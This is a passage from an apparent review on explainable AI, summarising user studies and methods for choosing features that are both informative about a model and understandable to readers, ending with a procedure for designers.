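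When participants moved on to new reviews, the display greyed out the highlighted words that the small model predicted they would find irrelevant. Participants could still see that the main model had used those words.

In the first study, 118 people judged the same 20 reviews, half of which the model had got wrong. Those who had given input found the AI more helpful than people who saw the ordinary explanations did. They also said it made the task easier and that they understood it better, but they found the session more mentally demanding. Their decisions were no more accurate, and they followed wrong predictions about as often. The group that wrote down its own words did slightly, but not significantly, worse than the others.

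One problem was that two of the 20 reviews accounted for a large share of everyone's mistakes. Another was that people who wrote down words gave only 11 different ones on average, while people who checked the model's words approved 52. The first group's ten most common words were all positive or neutral, like "masterpiece" and "heart". With so little to learn from, the small model often greyed out "best" and "like".

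### Fewer wrong predictions followed

In the second study, which had 161 participants, Lai and colleagues trained one small model on the majority judgments of the earlier group that had checked highlighted words. The new participants gave no input. Some saw the original 20 reviews and others saw randomly chosen ones. In both cases, the model was again wrong on half of the reviews.

| Random reviews | Ordinary explanations | Irrelevant words greyed out |
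|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Followed the model overall | 69.0% | 63.3% |
| Followed the model when it was wrong | 44.4% | 31.5% |

We can calculate from these figures that people followed correct predictions 93.6% of the time with ordinary explanations and 95.1% with the greyed-out ones, so nearly all of the improvement came from rejecting wrong predictions. In normal use, the model would be wrong on about 15% of reviews instead of half. If people reacted to right and wrong predictions as they did in the experiment, their accuracy would rise from about 88% to 91%.

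On the original 20 reviews, greying out words again didn't improve decisions. Lai and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the unusual sample, but the evidence that greying out words improves decisions therefore comes from one comparison between two groups of about 40 people.

The second study also separates the effect of the display from the effect of giving input. Participants again felt that they understood the model better, but they did not find it more useful or work faster, whereas people in the first study had found it more useful and worked somewhat faster. Lai and colleagues conclude that those gains came from giving input, which let people practise the task and feel in control. The gain in accuracy must have another cause, since nobody in the second study gave input.

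The likely cause is that greying out irrelevant words removed many highlighted words that didn't support the correct answer. The share of highlighted words that supported the correct answer rose from 35.9% to 43.5% when the model's prediction was wrong, but hardly changed when it was right (77.7% to 79.2%).

Achieving this may not have required learning anyone's preferences. For the people who had checked the model's words, the words greyed out most often included "this", "is" and "and", which a fixed list of common words would also catch. They also included "not" and "bad", which can be essential to a review's meaning. Lai and colleagues did not test a fixed list or random greying, so it is unclear how much the match with people's own judgments mattered.

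### Showing a model's formula

People might also decide better if a model used only a few understandable features and showed how it combined them. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested this in four experiments, in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

Participants saw a model that predicted apartment prices from either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Half of each group also saw the model's formula, with the amount each feature added to the price. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the researchers chose apartments for which both models predicted the same price, so any difference in people's behaviour must have come from how the model was presented.

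In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate.

| Model shown | Average error in guessing its prediction | Average gap between own estimate and prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 features, formula visible | $132,000 | $155,000 |
| 8 features, formula visible | $261,000 | $164,000 |
| 2 features, formula hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 |
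| 8 features, formula hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 |

People who saw the two-feature formula understood it well enough to predict the model's answers much better than the other groups did. Those who saw the eight-feature formula made the largest errors.

Understanding the simple model didn't lead people to follow its predictions more closely. People who saw its formula reported slightly more confidence in the predictions than people who saw the hidden eight-feature model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but relied on them no more. Greater reliance would have helped, because people's estimates for ordinary apartments were less accurate than the model's in every group.

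The last two apartments tested whether people could catch a bad prediction. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price was far too high. People who could see this in the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

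Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked the strange layout. Alternatively, people who could predict the model's answer may have stuck to that figure when they made their own estimate.

The third experiment changed the order. People estimated every price before they saw the model and then revised their estimates. This time, the formula made no difference to how well they caught the mistakes. It also made no difference to how far they moved towards the model's price on ordinary apartments. The researchers measured this as

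weight of advice = |second estimate − first estimate| / |model's price − first estimate|

Someone who moves from $1.0 million to $1.2 million after seeing a price of $1.4 million has a weight of 0.5.

In the fourth experiment, people weren't asked to guess the model's prediction, so they had no guess to stick to. Those who saw the formula were again worse at catching the mistakes, which suggests that too much information was at least part of the problem. The difference disappeared when a message warned that the apartment was unusual. People who saw the message corrected the price more, whether or not they saw the formula.

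Floor area and the number of bathrooms were the two most predictive features, and everyone knows what they mean. The explanation was therefore both informative about the model and intelligible to its readers. It helped them understand the model, but a message about the apartment, not the explanation, helped them catch the model's errors.

### Using one's own judgment to overrule a model

A reader who knows which features should matter can compare them with the ones the model used. To see how people do this, Chen, Liao and colleagues asked 26 people, most of whom had experience with machine learning, to think aloud (*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, 2023). Half judged from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000, and the rest judged someone's profession from an online biography.

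Each person first decided 16 cases alone and later saw them again with the model's predictions, six of which were wrong. For half the cases, the explanation showed how much each feature contributed to the prediction, according to LIME. For the other half, it showed the two most similar cases from the training data, with the model's prediction and the right answer for each.

Chen and colleagues found three ways people came to overrule the model. Some already had a strong opinion about the answer, like the participant who knew that truck drivers can earn a lot and decided to ignore the model. Others objected to the features in the explanation. Still others noticed a sign that the model was unreliable, for example that it had been wrong about both similar cases.

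| Task | Alone | With feature contributions | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% correct | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% correct | 64.4% | 71.2% |

Feature contributions often led people to give up a correct answer. When the model was wrong and people had been right on their own, they kept their answer 13 of 31 times after seeing feature contributions, compared with 24 of 38 times after seeing similar cases. In eight of the 18 instances where they gave up a right answer after seeing feature contributions, they said they weren't sure enough of their own view. In six, they agreed with the explanation. In the other four, they disagreed with it, for instance because the highlighted words seemed meaningless, but still followed the model.

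People also objected to features when the model was right. One person thought occupation should have had a larger weight. Even if such an objection is correct, it can be a bad reason to reject the prediction, because a slightly wrong weight may not change the answer.

Similar cases revealed two right answers that the feature contributions did not, an advantage unrelated to their format. Copying the most similar case's answer would have been about 60% accurate, so people still had to reason about the cases to reach 71%. Chen and colleagues treat the figures as exploratory because the study had only 26 participants.

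Eleven people said they preferred feature contributions, 10 preferred similar cases, and five had no preference. Of the 11 who preferred feature contributions, seven had done better with similar cases. They liked feature contributions partly because these were quick to read and guided their attention. Another participant complained that the highlighted words made them "think less".

### Changing a model's concepts

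People can correct features they object to in a concept bottleneck model, which raises accuracy if the corrections are always right. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested this with people whose corrections could be wrong.

In one study, 12 dermatology clinicians each diagnosed ten photographs as melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model used 22 concepts that dermatologists had chosen, such as "plaque" and "scale", and it classified seven of the ten photographs correctly. In the other study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that suggested moves based on concepts such as the player's card total. Some people had a very accurate model and others a less accurate one. Some saw no concepts, some saw them, and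 some could also change them with sliders.

Blackjack players agreed with the model on 86.7% of the moves for which they changed a concept and 77.1% of the moves for which they didn't. But Furby and colleagues counted a move as agreement if it matched any of the model's suggestions, before or after the change. Players who moved the concept sliders therefore had more suggestions to match, and could keep moving the sliders until the model suggested the move they already wanted. Agreement was 83.3% when only the last suggestion was counted.

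Clinicians, by contrast, agreed with the model less often on photographs for which they changed a concept (78.1%) than on the others (81.8%). Furby and colleagues take the higher figure as a sign of over-trust, because the model was right on only 70% of the photographs. They suggest that changing concepts helped people adjust their trust. Alternatively, clinicians may have used the sliders when they already doubted the prediction. They agreed with the model's first answer on only 65.6% of the photographs for which they changed a concept.

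Changing concepts did not significantly improve people's decisions in either study. Clinicians who changed concepts were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't. In blackjack, just seeing the concepts did seem to help. With the accurate model, players who saw them chose the right move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for players who saw only the suggestion. With the less accurate model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. Across both models, the improvement was barely significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which is weak evidence given how many comparisons Furby and colleagues made.

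The sliders may have helped so little because people changed concepts that didn't matter much to the model. Across the two studies, only 43 of 336 changes altered the model's answer. Corrections often made the concepts more accurate without improving the final prediction. Furby and colleagues conclude that people and models weighted the concepts differently, as Barker and colleagues had found with birds. Someone who corrects a familiar concept and sees no effect learns something true about the model but still has to diagnose the patient.

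### Preferred explanations and faithful ones

Researchers often evaluate explanations by asking people which ones they like. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), 41 people considered what a rejected loan applicant could change to get approval. 80.2% of the time, they chose suggestions based on their own views of which features mattered. These choices show what people want to see, but not whether seeing it would help them. The same is true of votes for an explanation with 16 concepts, or for "age" over "Gtp".

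Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, collected such opinions on a much larger scale. Their benchmark, PASTA, contains 633,000 ratings by 24 trained annotators, covering 20 explanation methods and 1,000 images. The annotators generally preferred heat maps laid on the image to lists of concepts. Among other things, they judged whether the explanation was "consistent with how I would explain the predicted class".

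Kazmierczak and colleagues then trained a program to predict the ratings. For answers to this question, its predictions correlated with the annotators' most common rating at about 0.5, compared with 0.84 for an individual annotator. They used the program to choose the most appealing heat map for each image from 13 methods, and checked whether this made the explanations less faithful. Their measure, faithfulness correlation, compares the importance a heat map gives to parts of an image with the effect of altering those parts.

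The chosen heat maps had an average faithfulness of 0.063, compared with 0.058 across all the methods. Kazmierczak and colleagues conclude that explanations can become more appealing without losing faithfulness. But a perfect correlation would be 1, so both averages were very low by this measure. The result also applies only to choosing among heat maps that existing methods had produced from the model.

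They got a different result when they used the predicted ratings to create a heat map. Their starting point was RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and checks how confident the model remains. They scored each pattern of hidden parts by

score = λ × predicted rating + (1 − λ) × model's confidence

With λ = 0, only the model's confidence counts, and with λ = 1, only the predicted rating does. Two images show the effect.

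| λ | First image: rating | First image: faithfulness | Second image: rating | Second image: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.13 | 0.098 | 2.82 | 0.069 |
| 0.7 | 4.19 | 0.087 | 2.96 | 0.073 |
| 1 | 4.32 | 0.033 | 3.15 | 0.067 |

For the first image, the predicted rating rose by less than 0.2 points while faithfulness fell by two thirds. For the second, faithfulness barely changed. Two images are too few to tell which result is typical, but the first shows that a heat map can become more appealing while describing the model less accurately. Kazmierczak and colleagues warn against setting λ to 1, because the explanation would then not depend on the model's behaviour.

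*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) describes a system that tries to balance what people like against what helps them. It chooses the type of explanation based on both a person's stated preferences and their performance on a task. People preferred this system to one that didn't adapt to them.

### Irrelevant features that don't bother people

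People may not count it as a fault even when an explanation reveals that a model relies on the wrong thing. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) showed 59 people photographs of trespassers near railway tracks, along with a simulated AI's verdict on whether each trespasser was in danger. To explain a verdict, they showed five other photographs that the AI supposedly treated as similar.

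If all five showed someone equally close to the tracks, the AI had used distance. If they all had the same background, the AI had used the background, which was irrelevant to the danger. Such an AI might fail at another location. An instruction video had explained this problem, using dogs as an example.

Participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100.

| Feature | Same in all five photographs | Varied |
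|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| What the person was doing | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

People gave higher ratings when the AI used relevant features, and the difference was larger for more relevant features. They did not give lower ratings when it used the background. Of the 59 people, 40 rated the same background and varied backgrounds within five points of each other, 14 preferred the same background, and five preferred varied ones.

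When the photographs varied in distance, which suggested that the AI had ignored the most important feature, people even gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same. They should have given the lowest ratings in this case, because the AI seemed to recognise danger only by its location.

Müller and Klausing suggest that people may have judged whether the features they were shown mattered for danger, which is an easier question than what the AI had learned. They may therefore have ignored the background because it didn't matter for danger. This habit would be harmless when people choose reasons for their own decisions, but when they check a model, an irrelevant feature may be the most important thing to notice.

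The participants were not railway experts, and the AI was not real. They may also have liked a constant background because it made the other differences easier to see. But an exactly repeated background should be much easier to notice than the patterns a real model might rely on, such as sunny weather.

### Leaving out unfamiliar features

An explanation limited to words that readers consider relevant can hide a model's mistake, as leaving out "problems" would for product reviews. It may also give readers a convincing reason that hardly affected the prediction. For example, if a model calls a film review negative mainly because it mentions a particular website, and only slightly because it contains the word "dull", the explanation would give "dull" as the reason.

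Leaving out irrelevant words can also expose a mistake. If "superb" were the only relevant word in the review, the explanation would contradict the negative prediction, and the reader would have reason to suspect a mistake. Lai and colleagues' display probably helped people in this way. Leaving out words misleads people instead when the remaining words support the wrong prediction.

The argument for leaving features out is that people learn nothing from an explanation they don't read. The apartment formula showed the cause of the error, but people who saw it corrected the error less than people who saw no formula. Some of Chen and colleagues' participants noticed meaningless words and followed the model anyway, and most of Müller and Klausing's participants ignored a repeated background. Such readers lose little when an explanation leaves out features they would ignore, and a shorter explanation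 may leave them more attention for the case itself.

That argument is strongest for people who can judge the case without the model, as anyone can with a film review. It is weaker for a clinician who is unsure of the diagnosis, and weaker still for a developer who has to repair the model. Some readers do notice faults. For example, Chen and colleagues' participants trusted predictions less when the explanation gave a high weight to gender. But even a careful reader can't notice a feature that the system has removed from the explanation.

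Lai and colleagues recognise this conflict between selecting features and being faithful to the model, which is why they greyed words out. Where faithfulness is critical, they suggest keeping the original explanation and adding extra highlights to the relevant parts. For finding a model's faults, they propose doing the opposite and drawing attention to features that the reader finds surprising. They didn't test either suggestion.

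A system can also keep the whole explanation and change only its order. Munduku (2026), in *Learning from How Users Interpret*, gave 122 people explanations of recommendations, with the same sentences in different orders. When the order followed what a person had picked out and connected in earlier explanations, they answered 86.5% of comprehension questions correctly. They answered 66.0% correctly when the order was based on another person's habits, and 63.9% when it was based on everyone else's.

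These tests measured understanding, so we don't know whether the participants would also have made better decisions. But they show that adapting an explanation to its reader can improve understanding, not just satisfaction, without removing any sentences. A reader who stops after the first two sentences could still miss a fault described in the last.

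## Ways to select features that are both informative and understandable

Readers who take in only two or three features depend on whoever chose them. Designers can use simple rules to choose the features, but different rules can produce very different explanations from the same scores.

### Three rules for six features

Suppose a guide to the eight invented bird species has room for two features. As before, the species are equally common and crown colour repeats nape colour. The table adds three features and an invented measure of understandability, the share of readers who can recognise each feature in a photograph.

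| Feature | How it divides birds 1 to 8 | Bits about the species | Readers who recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nape colour | 1, 2 / 3, 4 / 5, 6 / 7, 8 | 2 | 40% |
| Crown colour | 1, 2 / 3, 4 / 5, 6 / 7, 8 | 2 | 50% |
| Under tail colour | 1, 3, 5, 7 / 2, 4 / 6, 8 | 1.5 | 30% |
| Wing stripes | 1, 4, 5, 8 / 2, 3, 6, 7 | 1 | 80% |
| Size | 6, 8 / the rest | 0.81 | 90% |
| Shape | 8 / the rest | 0.54 | 100% |

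One rule takes the features with the most bits. Another makes a pool of the most informative features and takes the most understandable ones from it, as Rossberg and colleagues did with customer and health data. A third rule adds the two scores, using a weight w between 0 and 1:

score = w × (bits / 2) + (1 − w) × share of readers

Dividing by 2, the highest number of bits in the table, puts both scores on the same scale.

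| Rule | Features chosen | Bits if the reader recognises both | Average bits across readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most informative first | nape, crown | 2 | 1.4 |
| Pool of three | crown, nape | 2 | 1.4 |
| Pool of four | wing stripes, crown | 3 | 1.8 |
| Pool of five | size, wing stripes | 1.81 | 1.53 |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.3 | shape, size | 1.06 | 1.01 |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.45 | crown, size | 2.5 | 1.59 |
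| Weighted sum, w = 0.5 | crown, nape | 2 | 1.4 |

The last column is based on the assumptions that readers learn nothing from a feature they can't recognise, and that recognising one feature doesn't make them more likely to recognise the other. With crown colour and wing stripes, 40% of readers recognise both and get 3 bits. Another 40% recognise only the stripes and get 1 bit, 10% recognise only the crown and get 2 bits, and the rest get nothing. The average is 1.8 bits, the highest for any pair.

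A pool of four gives this pair, but a pool of three gives the two redundant features and a pool of five leaves out the crown. No value of w makes the weighted sum select this pair. Raising w from 0.45 to 0.5 gives information more weight, but the selected pair then provides less information, because the score counts 2 bits for the nape that the crown already provides.

Designers can fix this by recalculating how many bits each remaining feature adds after each choice. With w = 0.5, they choose crown colour first. The nape then adds nothing and its score falls to 0.2, while wing stripes add 1 bit and score 0.65, so they choose the stripes next. Under-tail colour would also add 1 bit, so choosing the stripes, which far more people recognise, loses no information.

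### Setting understandability and faithfulness separately

The bits in the bird example measure information about the true species. *UFO* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) explains a model instead, and lets the designer set separately how closely the explanation must match the model and how easy it must be to read.

Their method fits two linear functions. One estimates concepts from an image network's internal features, and the other predicts the network's output from those concepts. Fitting them minimises

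λ₁ × mismatch with the model's output + λ₂ × error in estimating the concepts

The designer sets faithfulness by choosing whether the explanation must reproduce the model's scores for every class or just its top answer, and sets understandability by limiting the number of concepts and choosing their form. Yes or no ("there is a bed") is the easiest form to read, followed by a probability and then an unrestricted number. For the yes-or-no form, the method uses people's labels for the photographs rather than the network's estimates.

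Ramaswamy and colleagues tried these settings on a scene model that chose between indoor and outdoor, among 16 groups of scenes, or among 365 scenes. The table gives the average distance between the explanation's scores and the model's, so lower is better.

| Model's choices | Match all scores, yes or no | Match all scores, unrestricted | Match top answer, yes or no | Match top answer, unrestricted |
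|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor or outdoor | 4.20 | 0.93 | 7.13 | 15.08 |
| 16 groups | 2.95 | 1.26 | 12.59 | 9.81 |
| 365 scenes | 4.12 | 2.20 | 60.43 | 23.80 |

Unrestricted numbers matched the model more closely than yes-or-no concepts in five of the six comparisons, which supports the trade-off that Ramaswamy and colleagues describe. The researchers suggest that developers use unrestricted numbers to match all the scores, and that laypeople may need yes-or-no concepts that match only the top answer. For the 365 scenes, this suggestion would give laypeople the explanation furthest from the model's scores.

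The settings also changed which concepts the researchers found most important for each scene. Top-ten lists from two different settings typically shared only one concept, or two for the indoor-outdoor model. For "bedroom", the top three yes-or-no concepts were bed, building and pillow when the explanation had to match all the scores, with "building" counting against "bedroom". When it had to match only the top answer, they were cap, buffet and saucepan.

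Redundant concepts may explain some of the disagreement. Before fitting, the researchers removed concepts that correlated with others, separately for each form, so "bed" could remain in one list of candidates and "pillow" in another. This can't explain the bedroom example, where both explanations started from the same candidates.

A single explanation is therefore only one of several possible descriptions of the model. Saucepans may still affect the model's output even if they aren't on the list. A designer could generate explanations under several settings, mark the concepts that keep appearing, and state which setting produced the displayed list.

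### Finding concepts that people can understand

*UFO* selects from concepts that people have already named, so it can't use a pattern that nobody has labeled. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ECO-Concept, a text classifier that finds its own concepts and uses language models to check whether they make sense.

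The classifier learns 20 concepts without any labels for them. Each concept gives every word in a text an attention score, and the last step chooses a label using only each concept's total score. After this first round of training, GPT-4o receives the ten texts in which a concept is most active. It either summarises the concept in at most ten words or reports that the highlighted words have no common meaning.

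A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, then gets the summary and highlights matching words in 100 texts. If the summary describes the concept well, these highlights should resemble the concept's own attention scores. Further training penalises the difference:

penalty for a concept = its importance × average squared difference between the two sets of scores

If a concept has no common meaning, its target scores are all zero, which pushes the classifier to stop using it. The cycle repeats until the summaries stop changing, which took at most three rounds. ECO-Concept was at least as accurate as an ordinary RoBERTa classifier on all seven tasks, including film reviews, news topics and fake news.

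In one user test, 24 people guessed the model's answers for 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles, first without an explanation and then with one from ECO-Concept or another method.

| Explanation | Beer reviews | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 70.8% |
| Concept-Shap | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 78.3% |
| Cockatiel | 96.7% | 83.3% |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 86.7% |

Three people judged each text, giving 60 answers per method and task, so ECO-Concept beat Cockatiel by one answer on beer and two on news. The explanations also showed how much each concept contributed to each possible label, so people could sometimes get the answer from those contributions without understanding the concept.

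A second test is more informative about the concepts themselves. Participants saw four highlighted examples and had to find the one that did not belong to the same concept as the others. With ECO-Concept, they succeeded 70% to 90% of the time, depending on the task, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. ECO-Concept beat the other methods on all seven tasks.

Even so, the language model found no clear meaning in 15% to 40% of the final concepts, although the classifier could still use them. The language model also has a larger vocabulary than most of the human readers it stands in for. It would accept "nape colour" as a clear summary, though many people would not know what to look for.

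In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues make image concepts easier to recognise by cutting up the pictures with the Segment Anything Model, which outlines objects and their parts. They then group the pieces that a network represents in similar ways. Each group becomes a concept, such as a part of an aeroplane.

In one test, 41 people saw a highlighted piece of an image and five groups of examples, and chose the group the piece belonged to. They were right 70.2% of the time with the new method, compared with 42.9% and 31.2% with two earlier methods. The researchers had excluded anyone who scored below 20%, the level of guessing. Participants found 67% of the new method's concepts recognisable.

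The method also measures what its concepts leave out by dividing the final weights for a class into a part the concepts cover and a remainder. In the paper's illustration, completeness is 0.66, so about a third of the importance lies outside the named concepts. Cutting out objects probably makes lighting or overall colour harder to capture, so such clues may end up in the remainder.

Some suspicious concepts were still visible when concepts were made recognisable. For a species of frog, one concept was human hands, presumably because people were holding the frogs in some of the photographs. A developer could see at a glance that the model might have learned the wrong clue.

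### Weighing an answer against the effort of getting it

A concept bottleneck model can ask a person about a concept it is unsure of, which gives designers another reason to care whether people understand it. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, choose each question by

score = α × uncertainty + β × influence − γ × cost

Uncertainty is the entropy of the model's prediction for the concept. Influence is the expected change in the probability of the model's current answer if the model knew the concept's true value. Cost is the effort or money needed to get that value. The researchers rescale all three to between 0 and 1 and tune the weights α, β and γ on separate data.

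With all the weights set to 1, a concept with an uncertainty of 0.9, an influence of 0.6 and a cost of 0.2 scores 1.3. If only a specialist can answer and the cost rises to 0.8, the score falls to 0.7. A less useful concept with an uncertainty of 0.5, an influence of 0.4 and a cost of 0.1 scores 0.8, so it would then be the better one to ask about.

Chauhan and colleagues consulted experts and gave chest X-ray findings a difficulty score of 1 if they were very easy to label, 3 if moderately difficult and 10 if very difficult. Taking these scores into account gave better predictions for the same total difficulty. When every question had the same score, asking five questions improved results by 5–10% over competing methods according to the paper's abstract, or by 20–25% over a fixed order of questions according to its results section.

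No people took part, because the answers came from labels in the datasets, and this matters most for the birds. For one photograph, a fixed order of questions began with clearly visible attributes such as bill shape, while the new method chose the colour under the tail, which was in shadow. The answer would help the model, but a person couldn't see that colour in the photograph either. Chauhan and colleagues gave all the bird questions the same cost because they thought non-experts could easily answer them, yet Barker and colleagues' participants had struggled with "under tail colour". A better cost would include the chance that the person doesn't know the term or can't see the feature.

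Choosing carefully which features to ask people about can save them much effort, if they answer correctly. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) halved a bird model's error by correcting the 12 yes-or-no values whose predictions were most uncertain, compared with 43 values chosen at random. Correcting whole attributes, such as all the values for nape colour, is closer to how a person would answer, but the saving was smaller, with 7 of the 28 attributes needed instead of 11.

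### Concepts that matter for a decision

A ranger who only needs to know whether a bird is protected gains nothing from a feature that separates two protected species, however informative it is about the species. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* applies this idea to programs that learn by trial and reward. A concept is relevant to a decision if leaving it out would make the program confuse situations that call for different actions.

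The method measures how much two situations s and s′ differ by

D(s, s′) = maximum over actions a of |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

Q(s, a) is the total future reward expected from taking action a in situation s. If every action has the same value in two situations, confusing them does no harm. The algorithm chooses a fixed number of concepts so that situations the concepts don't distinguish have Q-values as similar as possible.

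In a game where the player fetches a key and opens a door, the algorithm consistently chose concepts about the direction the player was facing, which two simpler selection rules missed. When the program could detect every concept perfectly, the algorithm beat the alternatives in four of five tasks, by margins from 5% in a boxing game to 159% in balancing a pole on a cart. It did poorly in the video game Pong. On the bird data, it came within 0.6% of the performance of the standard 112 concepts using 80.

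The paper also tests how much human corrections would help, but with a simulated user who corrected a random half of the concepts without making mistakes. With these corrections, the algorithm's concepts led to the highest reward in all four games tested, by margins ranging from 87% in the key-and-door game to 0.5% in boxing. The method assumes that people understand every concept on the original list, so a designer would have to check that first.

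### Teaching the unfamiliar concept

Designers can also keep an informative feature and help readers learn it. One sentence or an arrow on a picture is enough to explain "nape". Explaining a feature is harder when the model uses a pattern that people have no word for.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue for inventing new words for a model's concepts. A familiar name such as "sentiment" or "good" can mislead people into assuming that the model's concept is the same as theirs, whereas a new word reminds them that it may differ. Hewitt and colleagues prefer a new word to a long description in ordinary language because a word is easier to combine with other ideas, as "house" is in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

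To test the idea, they added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a Google language model, and trained only the numbers that represent that word. The training examples paired answers that Gemma had scored highly with answers it had scored poorly, so the word came to mean "good" by Gemma's own scoring. When prompted for answers that were extremely "good" in this sense, Gemma produced answers that it scored 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when prompted for the opposite.

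The word therefore had some of the intended effect on the model, but the researchers did not test whether people could learn what it meant. They acknowledge that one can refer to a concept without understanding it. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) describes an example from their later work. A model had learned a new word for single-sentence answers, and when asked for a synonym it gave "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" did make its answers much shorter, but the synonym does not explain the new word to people.

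Examples may convey features better than names do. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues used examples to teach four chess grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that went with particular plans, and kept those that contained information missing from human games and that another AI program could learn from examples.

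Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

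We calculate from the number of puzzles that the four players together went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, the fourth by only one answer, but no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, and the later puzzles may have been easier.

In some cases, the comments give better evidence of learning. One concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle on this concept, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn advance that would later weaken Black's king. The grandmaster had chosen a more natural bishop move but, after seeing the calculations, explained why provoking the pawn was clever. The grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

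Another player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about valuing space over material, but missed AlphaZero's move in a later puzzle on the same concept. Some players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one. Schut and colleagues suggest that players may have fallen back on old habits even when they had learned the concept.

These were some of the best players in the world, and they had time to study each position. Someone who reads one explanation of a loan decision lacks their background and has no reason to practise. Teaching a feature makes most sense when people will see it many times, as radiologists might, or when a short definition is enough.

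### A procedure for designers

These methods and the earlier experiments suggest an order of work:

1. Decide who the explanation is for, what they will do with it, and whether its features should be informative about the model's output or about the true label.
2. Ask some of those readers to use each feature. Have them find it in a picture or explain a value, then say how it should affect the prediction. Their mistakes show whether the problem is the name, the visibility or the link to the outcome.
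3. Fix what can be fixed without losing information. Spell out abbreviations, restore ordinary units and define terms that readers will meet often.
4. Choose features by how much information they add to the ones already on the list. When two add about the same, take the one that more readers could use. Try several pool sizes or weights, because one setting may happen to give a poor set.
5. Decide whether the model itself will use only these features. If it will, compare its accuracy on new data with that of a model that uses everything.
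6. If the model will keep using other features, measure how much the explanation leaves out. Where possible, let readers change the selection, and grey features out instead of deleting them.
7. Test the finished explanation on cases where the model is wrong as well as cases where it is right.

For a feature attribution method such as SHAP, a simple measure of what is missing is

share left out = sum of |contributions| of unnamed features / sum of |contributions| of all features

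The vertical bars mean that negative contributions count as positive. Suppose an explanation of a loan decision includes two features that raised the predicted risk by 4 and 2 points, but omits one that raised it by 3 and another that lowered it by 3. The omitted contributions cancel out, so the included features seem to explain the whole prediction. But by this measure, the explanation leaves out half of the total, 6 of 12 points.

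This works only for features that the designer can list. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) look for signs that a model relies on something people have no concept for. They imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. This person expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But on a round Earth, going deeper underground shortens both distances, measured along the curved surface at that depth. The contradiction reveals that the person is missing a concept, in this case depth.

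Parisini and colleagues search for similar contradictions between named concepts and patterns they extract from a network without labels. In simulations, their score was correctly higher for a round Earth than for a flat one only when they compared concepts by their effect on the prediction. The method can help a designer notice that the list of concepts is incomplete, but someone still has to work out what the missing concept is.

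An explanation should also tell readers that it leaves features out. In the apartment experiment, a short warning helped people where the whole formula did not. A brief note may therefore work better than a long list of the omitted features, though that experiment did not test notes about omissions. For the loan decision, the note could read, "This explanation names two of the four features the model used. The other two had just as much influence, but in opposite directions." A link to the full list would let an applicant see the other two.
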